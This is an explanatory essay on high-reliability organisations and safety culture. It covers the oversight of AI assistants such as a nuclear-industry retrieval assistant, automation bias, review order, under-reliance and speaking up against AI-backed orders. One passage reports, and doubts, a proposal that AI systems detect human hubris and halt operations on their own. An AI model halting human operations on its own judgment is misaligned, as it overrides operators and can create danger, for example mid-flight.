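# Safety Culture and Cultural Norms in the Safe Deployment of AI Assistants in High-Reliability Organisations

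## High-reliability organisations, safety culture and the AI assistants they use

A high-reliability organisation (HRO) runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Researchers developed the idea by studying nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical power grid. Safety specialists have since applied it to aviation and, more as an aspiration, to hospitals. Many HROs are now adopting AI assistants, which give a human operator information, advice or drafts, or act under the operator's supervision. The operator is the pilot, controller, nurse or reactor operator who uses the assistant and is accountable for the task.

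Whether somebody catches an AI assistant's mistake before it does harm depends partly on the software and partly on the habits of the people around it: how they check, whether a junior colleague may object, what they report and whom they blame afterwards. Those habits are much older than AI assistants, and descriptions of them usually start with the research on high-reliability organisations (HROs).

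### Five practices

In 1999 the organisational researchers Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised the findings on HROs as five practices. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) restates them for computer scientists.

*Preoccupation with failure* means staff treat a period without incidents as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They study near misses as well as accidents, because the worst failures may be ones nobody has seen yet. For example, a nurse who picks up the wrong vial but notices before any patient is harmed still files a report.

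*Reluctance to simplify* means continuing to consider more than one explanation for an event. HROs mix kinds of expertise, rotate people between jobs and hold frequent adversarial reviews, in which colleagues try to disprove a conclusion. If a pump trips twice in a month and the shift blamed the first trip on a faulty sensor, someone from another trade has to suggest what else could have caused the second.

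*Sensitivity to operations* means that a small group always has a detailed picture of what the system is doing and keeps checking whether known inputs explain it. For example, an air traffic controller who sees an aircraft descend slightly early asks the pilot why, even when no other aircraft is nearby.

*Commitment to resilience* means practising for surprises. Teams rehearse combining familiar procedures in new ways and quickly forming a group around a problem nobody planned for. A hospital ward might run a drill in which the power and the electronic records fail together.

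The last practice has two names. Weick and his colleagues called it *under-specification of structures*, meaning that anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations, and that news of an anomaly spreads widely instead of going up a fixed reporting line. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, use a later name, *deference to expertise*, which emphasises that the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank. For example, a trainee who smells burning stops the test, and the plant manager waits for the electrician's decision.

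### The objection that accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued that no set of habits could be enough. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which followed the failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, is about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways its designers did not foresee. A tightly coupled system has little slack between its parts, so a fault spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening. When a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a catastrophe that no procedure covers. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

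Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators began their studies partly in reaction to Perrow. They went to organisations that run the technology he had in mind and asked how those organisations avoid accidents, and the five practices are their answer.

The two sides may not contradict each other. Perrow argues that accidents must happen eventually, which some decades of good operation cannot refute. The HRO researchers make claims about how often accidents happen and how far they spread, and Weick and Sutcliffe accept that an HRO still makes errors, though these do not disable it. However, when researchers pick organisations with good records and describe what the staff do, they do not show that the practices caused the records. They would need to compare them with similar organisations that lack the practices.

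Anyone deciding whether to introduce an AI assistant has reason to take both arguments seriously. On Perrow's view, the assistant is one more part that can interact with the others, even when its purpose is safety. The HRO research gives some reason to think the people around it can still make accidents less likely.

### Hospitals

Many hospitals aim for high reliability. In 2013, Chassin and Loeb of the Joint Commission, which accredits or certifies more than 20,000 US health care organisations, judged that the typical hospital was "quite far" from that goal. They cited estimates that infections caught during care killed 99,000 Americans a year in hospitals, and that compliance with hand-washing rules was around 40 percent.

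One of Chassin and Loeb's examples is the three-step protocol that the Joint Commission itself introduced to prevent operations on the wrong patient or body part. Staff verify the patient and procedure, mark the site, and pause for a last check before the first cut. Wrong-site operations continued, and Chassin and Loeb blame over-simplification, because the protocol does not cover errors that can be made earlier, when a clerk schedules the operation.

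Medical alarms are a closer parallel to AI assistants. Monitors and pumps can sound several hundred times per patient per day, and perhaps 85 to 99 percent of the alarms signal no danger. Staff respond by turning the volume down, resetting the limits or ignoring the sound. The Joint Commission's voluntary reporting programme recorded 98 alarm-related events between 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Each device may have worked as its maker intended, but the trouble came from adding many of them to a ward where nobody was responsible for the total number of alarms.

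These figures are old, and the overall verdict rests partly on Chassin and Loeb's own experience of accreditation, so it should not be read as a measurement of hospitals in 2026. Another of their points is less dated. They knew of no well-documented blueprint for turning a low-reliability organisation into an HRO, and they thought a sudden conversion could backfire, because if every worker began reporting every unsafe condition at once, the reports would overwhelm the people who had to fix the problems.

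### Safety culture and safety climate

*Safety culture* consists of the lasting shared values, beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety. It keeps people following the five practices when nobody is watching and the schedule is tight.

The term "safety culture" dates from the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. The accident showed that a poor safety culture could defeat every hardware and software defence in a plant, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. Aviation took up the idea later. Even after an airliner crashed at Kegworth in England in 1989, the industry thought that good training, sound cockpit design, written procedures and formal safety management systems would be enough. Europe's air traffic providers changed their minds after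 two collisions, one on a runway at Milan's Linate airport in 2001 and one in mid-air over Überlingen in 2002. A safety management system contained the knowledge of how to operate safely, but culture determined whether people acted on it.

*Safety climate* is how staff perceive safety at a given moment, usually measured by questionnaire. Research on climate is older than the term "safety culture", and writers often treat the two as the same. The EUROCONTROL paper compares climate to mood and culture to personality. If a hospital surveys its nurses a month after an assistant arrives and finds them enthusiastic, it has measured climate. Their enthusiasm may fade within months, and it is weak evidence of what they will do when the assistant and a senior doctor agree but both look wrong.

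A cultural norm is an unwritten expectation about behaviour, and an operator's norms come from at least three sources. National culture affects, among other things, how openly people may contradict someone older or more senior. Professional culture comes with training, and pilots, surgeons and reactor operators each learn their own profession's ideas of what a competent person does alone and what someone else should check. Organisational culture belongs to the particular airline, hospital or plant. Teams also develop their own norms within these cultures.

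The layers can conflict. For example, a first officer may think her captain has just accepted bad advice from an assistant to divert to another airport. Under her airline's policy she should speak up, and she was trained to cross-check, but she may have grown up where correcting a superior in front of others is an insult. The organisation deploying the assistant can rewrite its policy in a week, but it has only some influence over training and almost none over upbringing.

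### What an AI assistant is

"AI assistant" covers anything from a search box to a system that flies the aircraft while a human watches, and the norms that matter vary across that range. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a six-level scale, which *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* summarises as follows.

| Level | Type of system | Division of work |
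|---|---|---|
| 1A | Machine learning support | Software supports the operator; aviation already uses it |
| 1B | Cognitive assistant | Comparable to advanced automation support |
| 2A | Cooperative agent | Completes tasks when the operator demands them |
| 2B | Collaborative agent | Works with human colleagues, takes initiative, carries out tasks and can negotiate |
| 3A | AI executive agent | Runs the operation; a human oversees it and can intervene |
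| 3B | Fully autonomous AI | Runs everything; no human can intervene |

HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, provides examples. At level 1B, a cockpit assistant helps a single pilot recover from a sudden shock by directing attention to the instruments that matter, while the pilot stays in charge. A level 2B assistant works with the crew to decide where to divert when weather closes an airport, considering fuel, runway length and passengers' onward connections. At level 3A, a system coordinates drones and sky-taxis over a city, and its human overseer steps in only when necessary.

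An assistant in the sense used here can operate at any level from 1A to 3A. Level 3B is excluded because it has no operator to supervise the system. The operator's job changes considerably as the level rises. At level 1, the assistant's advice, including any errors in it, has no effect until a person acts on it. At 3A, the system carries on unless a person stops it, so a distracted or deferential overseer in effect approves whatever it does.

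### A deployment: the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) is an AI assistant for staff at North American nuclear plants. Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, built it with three industry bodies: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which issues standards and collects reports of operating experience; EPRI, a research institute; and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, says in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* that these groups chose his company through a competitive process that began in 2025.

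*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation by an EPRI manager to a symposium of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists INPO as the pilot's sponsor and EPRI as its project manager. The eight-member oversight committee consists of the three industry bodies and five power companies: Constellation, PG&E, Southern, NextEra and the Canadian utility OPG. Most of the organisations that oversee the tool are therefore also its prospective users, so they have reason to want it to be safe and some reason to want it to succeed.

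NIVA has two parts. Its Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions using NRC guides, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Its Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events across the industry. An engineer with a sticking valve can look for other plants that had the same problem, then ask follow-up questions about the results.

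NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation. A retrieval model represents passages as lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When a user asks a question, the software finds the closest passages, and a generative model uses them to write an answer with inline citations to the source records. The retrieval models, called FERMI, learned nuclear vocabulary from more than 53 million pages of NRC data. The 2024 EUROCONTROL paper raised doubts about whether a chatbot like ChatGPT could serve strict operational use, because the details an operator needs are not necessarily on the internet. NIVA partly addresses this concern by drawing on the industry's own documents.

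Citations let a user check what an answer contains, but they are much less useful for finding what it leaves out. If the search returns four past valve failures and misses a fifth, every citation can be correct and the engineer can still be misled. Automation bias includes both accepting a system's output without enough checking and missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

Atomic Canyon lists no functions that involve operating plant equipment. NIVA works on knowledge shared across the industry and runs on Neutron, Atomic Canyon's software platform. The company also installs Neutron inside individual plants, where it connects to their procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. In an interview relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, Lauderdale cited regulation and risk in saying that AI will not make decisions about running plants in the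 short or long term. That is a chief executive's expectation, and even if it holds, a wrong answer could still affect a reactor in the ordinary way, through the person who reads it.

A troubleshooting assistant still in development will shorten the route. NEI Magazine (a trade journal unrelated to the institute) expects it to suggest likely points of failure and walk staff through a problem step by step. Austin's schedule in March put the module's release in the second quarter of 2026, but by August the developer was promising only a pilot later in the year.

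On 18 August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that, after a six-month pilot, NIVA was available to every commercial plant that belongs to the three industry bodies. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum* as reporting that nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI for their operations this year and that most accepted, but this counts AI products from several companies. How many plants use NIVA, and how often, is not public.

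Press coverage adds less independent evidence than the number of outlets suggests. Austin's slides confirm the project's structure and purpose, though EPRI is a party to it. The launch, the partners and the basic functions are well enough established. The statement that users "have already started to see benefits" comes from the developer, Atomic Canyon, which gives no accuracy rate, user count or figure for how often anyone opens a cited record. Sources even disagree about the size of the best-known customer, Constellation, which has 26 reactors according to Atomic Canyon and 21 according to World Nuclear News. NEI Magazine makes the strongest claim, that field testing of an earlier product at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved the AI could work without dangerous errors. It offers no data, and no field trial could prove that. Austin was more careful in March and labelled all his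 screenshots of the tool as unverified output.

### The people and the AI as one organisation

NIVA would probably sit at about 1B on EASA's scale, although the scale was not written for nuclear plants. NIVA's answers have no effect unless a person acts on them, so the safety of the deployment cannot be judged from the software alone. More generally, Dietterich notes that every AI system has a human organisation around it, and argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as an HRO.

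He also applies the five practices to how builders should design AI systems. The systems should monitor themselves, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses. They should combine diverse models so that one model's error does not determine the result, and people should be able to understand the systems' structure and predict their behaviour. The systems should also support improvised planning and estimate who knows what, including the limits of their own competence, so that problems reach the right person.

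Dietterich also proposes that AI systems monitor the organisation for complacency, over-confidence and hubris, and have the power to halt operations when they detect them. This is the least convincing part of his argument. He gives no evidence that software can detect hubris, and many hazardous operations, such as a flight in progress, are dangerous to halt.

Dietterich advises organisations not to deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. He gives the example of police in South Wales, who used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about nine alerts in ten were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could accept this error rate if officers check every alert and look for patterns in the errors. He then considers the same technology in an officer's body camera during a confrontation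 with someone who may be armed. The officer has no time to check anything, and it is hard to imagine a procedure that would help.

Dietterich argues his thesis in a short note, without an experiment behind it, and its implications depend on how strictly one reads it. He concludes that only organisations that maintain high reliability should be given AI. Taken literally, and given Chassin and Loeb's verdict, that would have kept high-risk AI out of the average American hospital in 2013, including uses that might have prevented some of the harm they describe. His police example supports a narrower reading, in which one assesses the task and the time and people available for it. An engineer who asks NIVA about past valve failures a week before a maintenance shutdown can open the cited reports and ring the plant that wrote them, while a control-room crew responding to an alarm may have time only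 to read the answer.

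## How checking habits decide whether an assistant's errors are caught

### From an answer to an action

Suppose a maintenance engineer asks an assistant such as NIVA why a valve keeps sticking. The assistant replies that other plants traced the fault to hardened grease, and cites three event reports. The engineer writes a work order to change the grease, her supervisor signs it, and a technician does the job. If the real cause is a bent stem, one of these three people has to notice for the error to be caught.

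The engineer could open the reports and see whether those valves resemble hers. Whether she does depends a lot on her workload. If reading them takes forty minutes and she has eleven other work orders to finish, a team that admires speed will see the reading as fussy. Managers add production pressure, because a reactor earns nothing during a maintenance shutdown. A manager who asks every morning why a job is late can lead engineers to skip checks without ever telling them to.

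The plant may intend the supervisor's signature as independent verification, in which a second qualified person works out the answer without relying on the first. However, a supervisor who reads the work order, finds it sensible and signs has relied on the same assistant as the engineer. The written rule is the same in both cases, and the team's norm determines whether the supervisor checks the answer independently before signing.

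The technician has the last chance to catch the assistant's error, while she has the valve open. If her team habitually asks what else could explain a fault, she may check the stem before she reassembles the valve.

Some workers already treat an assistant's output as unfinished. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, including long-term fieldwork among hospital documentation specialists. These specialists treated the codes that software proposed for patient records as a "rough draft", which they corrected and took full responsibility for. The review also warns of passive checking and hidden work. Staff spend time verifying outputs, settling disagreements and recording their reasons, but measures of time saved tend to leave this work out. Managers who count the time saved but not the time spent checking will set schedules that leave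 no time for checks.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how checking and accuracy combine:

uncaught errors = answers × error rate × (1 − share checked × share of errors a check finds)

The table applies it to 1,000 answers. The figures are made up and do not describe any real assistant.

| Case | Error rate | Errors made | Share checked | Share of errors a check finds | Uncaught errors |
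|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker assistant, frequent checks | 5% | 50 | 90% | 80% | 14 |
| Better assistant, rare checks | 2% | 20 | 20% | 80% | about 17 |
| Better assistant, frequent checks | 2% | 20 | 90% | 80% | about 6 |
| Weaker assistant, frequent but poor checks | 5% | 50 | 90% | 40% | 32 |

The better assistant makes 30 fewer errors than the weaker one, but about three more of its errors go uncaught when users rarely check its answers. Users would have to check more than about 38 percent of its answers to leave fewer than 14 errors uncaught.

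People may check an assistant less as it becomes more accurate, because their checks find fewer errors. An engineer finds an error about once in every 25 checks of the weaker assistant, but only about once in every 63 checks of the better one. After fifty checks that find nothing, she may reasonably wonder whether another is worth her time.

The formula counts all errors as equally serious and all answers as equally likely to be checked, whereas people tend to check the answers that matter most or look odd. Checking odd-looking answers helps if wrong answers look odd, but a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. The formula also omits the harm done by rejecting correct answers, so more checking always appears better.

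### The evidence on automation bias

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper from the Breakthrough Institute, Stein (2026) applies research on automation bias to people who review nuclear safety documents with AI help. He describes its two forms as errors of omission (missing problems the system did not flag) and errors of commission (accepting what it got wrong). For Stein, the main question is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors.

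Most of Stein's numbers come from medicine. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written patient cases. Stein reports that accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with an explanation, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not statistically different from the drop without one.

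The harm from bad advice was therefore roughly two and a half to four times the benefit from good advice. Whether the AI helps overall depends on how often its advice is bad. If the biased advice is treated as a stand-in for a wrong answer, a rough calculation suggests that clinicians would still gain on average as long as fewer than about one case in five came with bad advice. In a more recent trial by Goh and colleagues, also covered in Stein's paper, help from GPT-4 raised physicians' accuracy in assessing chest pain from 47 to 65 percent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 percent for another.

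The older experiments isolate the harm more directly. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues had junior doctors read electrocardiograms alongside deliberately incorrect software interpretations, and the doctors' accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent. In other studies, clinicians who consulted an automated aid changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6 to 11 percent of cases. Some of these experiments are more than twenty years old, and the software had little in common with today's assistants. But one tested clinicians with an online search system, which is fairly close to what NIVA does.

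Good intentions do not seem to be enough to catch an automated system's errors. Mosier and colleagues (1998) studied pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but who did so when the alert appeared in a simulator.

Adding a second person may not be enough either. An experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation missed. People who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely following a procedure protected people less. For the valve, this suggests that two signatures give little assurance if each signatory believes the other checked.

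Stein acknowledges that direct evidence is scarce because AI has been used little in nuclear review so far. Most of the experiments he cites involve decisions taken in seconds or minutes, while a licensing review takes months or years. Reviewers with that much time face less pressure to accept the first answer, and several layers of staff may look at the same document. But he expects that reviewers will slowly get used to an AI that is usually right, start to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, and possibly lose the skill to check its work. The experiments make this prediction plausible, but nobody has yet measured these effects in a nuclear regulator.

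### Why a check should start without the answer

An assistant's answer directs where the person checking it looks. The three reports it cites will confirm hardened grease as a cause, but they will not lead the engineer to consider bent stems. If she lists every cause she can think of before reading the answer, she can see any difference between her list and the assistant's.

The last row of the table models this kind of weak check. Staff still check 90 percent of the answers, so an audit that counted checks would show no change. But each check finds only half as many errors as before, and uncaught errors rise from 14 to 32.

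Stein proposes that a qualified reviewer form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output. He would require this only for findings that matter to safety, since doing everything twice would not be worth the effort. He also wants organisations to track how often reviewers accept or change the AI's findings, and to plant errors to see whether anybody notices them.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, tries to quantify how much the order matters in hazard analysis, where engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone. The "competence shadow" is his term for the narrowing of an engineer's thinking when she starts from an AI's list. For example, an AI analysing a care robot might list mechanical faults and collisions but omit how a resident with dementia could react to the robot. An engineer working through that list may not think of it either.

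He proposes four causes, and gives each a multiplier for the share of the engineer's ability that survives it:

- The AI's categories limit which hazards she thinks of (0.8).
- She spends most of her effort verifying what is on the list, leaving little for what is missing from it (0.3).
- She doubts and drops some hazards that she found and the AI did not (0.7).
- Managers cut the time for the analysis because the AI produced its draft so quickly (0.6).

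Siddique assumes that an analyst working alone would find 85 percent of hazards and that the AI finds 65 percent. His formula multiplies the factors that weaken her search when she works from the AI's list, which leaves her with about a tenth of her normal ability to find hazards. She then finds only about 9 percent of the hazards the AI missed, bringing the total to 68 percent, less than she would have found alone. If she does her own analysis first and then asks the AI for gaps, the formula gives 90 percent.

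All of this is theory. Siddique chose the multipliers as plausible illustrations and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Research on anchoring and automation bias gives some support for the existence of the first three effects, but not for their size or for the assumption that they multiply.

The comparison is also uneven because Siddique's formula for the human-first method leaves out time cuts, which he says would affect that method too. With the same 40 percent cut, the human-first figure drops from 90 to about 67 percent, no better than starting from the AI's list. He also scores a method in which people and the AI work separately and then combine their results. Its score is 88 percent with three human analysts. With one, the formula gives 84 percent, slightly less than his figure for an engineer working alone, though still well above 68 percent.

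On his own assumptions, asking people to think first helps only if managers give them time to do it. An organisation that introduces this rule while shortening the schedule may gain very little from it.

### The dispute over nuclear licensing

Much the same disagreement has become public in nuclear licensing, where an operator has to show a regulator that it controls its plant's risks. Several companies now offer AI that drafts the licensing documents. Lloyd's Register, working with Microsoft, has described drafts "ready for review and refinement". Siddique warns about this order of work, in which AI writes the draft and people then review it.

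AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Guerra and Khlaaf, argues that this misunderstands what the documents are for. Licensing continues throughout a plant's life, and the paperwork is there so that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. On this view, an engineer who works out how a cooling pump could fail learns about the pump, and the document records that she did so. If software writes the analysis and she edits it, the regulator may receive an equally good document from an operator who understands the plant less well.

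Guerra and Khlaaf add that small mistakes in licensing could cascade into catastrophic ones, and that political deadlines make careful review harder. A US executive order of May 2025 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months, and they say this deadline may push regulators to depart from safety processes. Neither author opposes nuclear power, and Guerra says in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that it is safe because people spend so much time on licensing and learning from what goes wrong.

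The institute goes further in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, which calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear-energy permitting. It argues partly that language models make many factual errors, citing research that includes a 2024 paper. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the argument about understanding would apply even to a model that made no mistakes.

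The industry has mostly made a general case for the technology rather than answering this argument directly. Some of that case was made before the report appeared. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) describes a plan by Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Atomic Canyon to speed up licensing while using detailed computer simulations to ensure that designs are safe. Rumsey (2025), writing for Oak Ridge, calls paperwork one of the things AI does best. The drafting companies also say that people review the result, but the experiments above suggest that reviewing a finished draft is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

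The industry has a good point about clerical work. A licence application involves a lot of formatting and cross-referencing, which teaches an engineer little about the equipment. In Siddique's model, an AI that does only this sort of task lowers quality by about one percentage point, as long as its role doesn't spread into the analysis. A total ban would give up the saving on clerical work. Guerra and Khlaaf are more persuasive about the analysis. An operator could test their concern by asking the responsible engineer to explain the analysis without the document in front of her.

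### Ignoring good advice

Under-reliance means ignoring or rejecting a system's advice when it is right. An operator who distrusts everything the assistant produces will seldom act on its errors, but she will also miss problems it could have found.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service between September 2018 and December 2019. Dispatchers, mostly nurses, must recognise a cardiac arrest over the phone so that they can coach the caller through resuscitation. Software analysed the words spoken in each call to identify suspected cardiac arrests. In about half of the suspected cases, chosen at random, it showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen, and in the rest it showed none.

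The trial compared only calls in which a patient registry later confirmed an arrest. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 percent) and missed the other 22. Those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5 percent). The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, although the software had usually detected it some 20 seconds earlier.

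Across the 169,049 calls it processed, the software identified 85.0 percent of the 1,110 confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5 percent for the dispatchers. But about 82 percent of its alerts were false, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software did not explain its predictions. A dispatcher who had seen four or five false alerts for every true one had some reason to trust what she heard on the call over the software's alert.

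The two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests and send 2.7 percent more ambulances. The service as a whole should decide whether that is a good trade. The trial's protocol told dispatchers to send an ambulance and a physician at once if they heeded an alert, but left them free to ignore it, so in effect each dispatcher decided alone during the call. Blomberg and colleagues thought afterwards that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

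The trial does not prove that the alerts had no effect. Its designers chose a sample large enough to detect a ten-point improvement, but it included only arrests that the software had spotted, which were probably easier to recognise. Dispatchers without the alert already caught 90.5 percent of them, so a ten-point improvement was impossible. The software is also old now. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, reports that AI-assisted dispatch is in use in several parts of the world, while dispatchers using traditional methods still miss up to a quarter of arrests in the first call.

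Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found that people trusted a machine both too much and too little under the same conditions, so an employer may not be able to split staff into two groups and train each differently. They asked 80 students to sort good products from faulty ones with an automated aid. The aid was right 90 percent of the time for half the students, which was better than they could do alone, and 70 percent of the time for the other half, which was worse.

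Students with the good aid followed it too little, and those with the poor aid followed it when they should have ignored it. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right improved their use of the good aid but not of the poor one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the aid as a teammate and shared the decisions with it, without settling who was responsible for what. This is a guess made after the fact, based on an experiment in which students sorted pictures of bars, but a workplace can still make those responsibilities explicit.

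### Rail signallers who work beside their automation

Experienced operators may do better. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) studied 21 British rail signallers, all with at least five years' experience of Automatic Route Setting. This system sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. It gives no advance notice of its actions, so signallers watch and step in when they expect a poor decision. The researchers observed 24 sessions of 90 minutes at eight workstations, recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds, and gave out a questionnaire about trust.

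All the signallers agreed that the system performed well in normal running, and most thought it performed badly during disruption. Only one chose to work without it during the observations. The rest let it set most of the routes and intervened for a few seconds at a time, which took up 9 percent of the session on average. Balfe and colleagues infer that signallers learn in which situations they can rely on the system and take over in the others. The signallers' answers fit that inference, but the study observed people who were already experienced and did not track how they learned.

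Signallers at matching workstations with nearly identical traffic differed considerably in how often they intervened. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They rated its competence about the same as those who intervened often did, even though laboratory studies had found that competence was one of the strongest influences on trust. The comparison involved 19 people and dozens of statistical tests, so a few of the differences probably arose by chance.

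The study also did not record whether the interventions were correct. A signaller who rarely steps in may have judged the system well, or may have stopped looking for its mistakes. The researchers raise the second possibility because the signallers who spent more time on things other than signalling, such as chatting or reading the paper, also had more confidence in routing decisions they were unsure about. Still, none of them left his workstation for as long as three minutes, even when the automation was running every train.

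## Speaking up, blame and the reporting of AI errors

The rail signallers could overrule their automation without asking anyone. But many operators work in teams, where a person who spots an error also has to tell a colleague, who is often more senior. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong, for example, may have to tell the charge nurse who has just acted on it.

### Authority gradients and crew resource management

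An authority gradient is the difference in perceived status between people in a team, which affects who will challenge whom. Where the gradient is steep, a first officer who sees her captain turn towards the wrong runway may assume he has a reason, or object so mildly that he doesn't notice. Psychological safety is the shared belief that one can question, object or admit an error without punishment. A team can have a steep gradient and still be psychologically safe. For example, a surgeon may far outrank her trainee but have shown, by how she responded to earlier interruptions, that she welcomes them.

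Airlines have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, when crew resource management (CRM) training began after NASA found that pilot error played a part in most air crashes. CRM teaches crews how to communicate, cross-check and make decisions, and it teaches junior crew to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues describe its purpose as avoiding errors, catching those that happen and limiting the damage from those that aren't caught.

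In 1997 and 1998, observers sat in on about 320 flights at three airlines and recorded at least one crew error on 64 percent of them. Most of these errors did no harm. On one flight, a first officer entered a wrong waypoint in the flight computer and the crew caught it at the cross-check. On another, a first officer ran the after-takeoff checklist from memory. The captain noticed but said nothing, and the first officer failed to raise the landing gear. A shallow authority gradient, which makes it easier for junior crew to challenge senior crew, would not have been enough here because it was the captain who kept quiet.

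CRM did not work equally well everywhere. Helmreich and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the early courses and pilot error was unclear. At one seminar, a pilot said checklists were "for the lame and weak". They also acknowledge that the training became less effective when companies applied it "mindlessly" to other groups, including maintenance staff and nuclear plant crews. A hospital that buys an airline's course to prepare its nurses for an AI assistant may also find it less effective.

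Staff who work well together may still not challenge their seniors. Liston, O'Connor and Ward (2023), in *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital*, surveyed the intensive care unit of Ireland's largest acute teaching hospital. Just under half of the staff invited replied. Of these 101 people, 98 percent rated patient safety as good or better, and 90 percent of answers to the questions on teamwork were positive. The survey also asked whether staff speak up when someone with more authority does something unsafe. On this question, the unit scored 23 percent below the average in an international database, and lower than any score in it.

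### An ally or one more authority

An AI assistant can make it harder for staff to object to an order. *AI enters the exam room*, in Scientific American, describes a Nevada nurse, Adam Hart, who was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order and cited the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

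This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The alert may have been correct, since a patient with failing kidneys can also have sepsis. The danger came from treating the alert as a decision about what to do next. Because of the alert, Hart was defying a protocol and a computer system as well as disagreeing with another nurse, and neither nurse could find out from the system whether it had taken the catheter into account.

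Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, was less free to refuse. She was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for her patient's leukaemia, but hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

People sometimes defer to a computer as if it outranked them. Helmreich and colleagues suggested 25 years ago that pilots in some countries treat the computer as a high-status crew member whom nobody questions. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a more recent case, in which a doctor at Duke University's hospital advised colleagues to trust the hospital's sepsis software because it was probably smarter than clinicians.

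The same software, Sepsis Watch, also gave nurses a reason to speak up, though they still needed clinical evidence to persuade doctors. It estimated each emergency patient's risk of sepsis, and rapid response nurses took the scores to the doctors. Elish and Watkins report in *Repairing Innovation* that much of this work consisted of negotiating professional hierarchies. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses learned the team's schedules and asked how the doctors were doing to judge their moods. They could not see why the software had flagged a patient, so they gathered more information "to arm ourselves for that phone call", as one put it.

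An assistant's output therefore tends to strengthen whichever side it agrees with. A first officer who doubts the captain's decision can cite the output if it supports her, but if it supports the captain, she has to contradict both him and the assistant, even though he may have taken his view from the assistant and added nothing independent. One easy remedy would be for the captain to ask for her opinion before either of them reads the recommendation.

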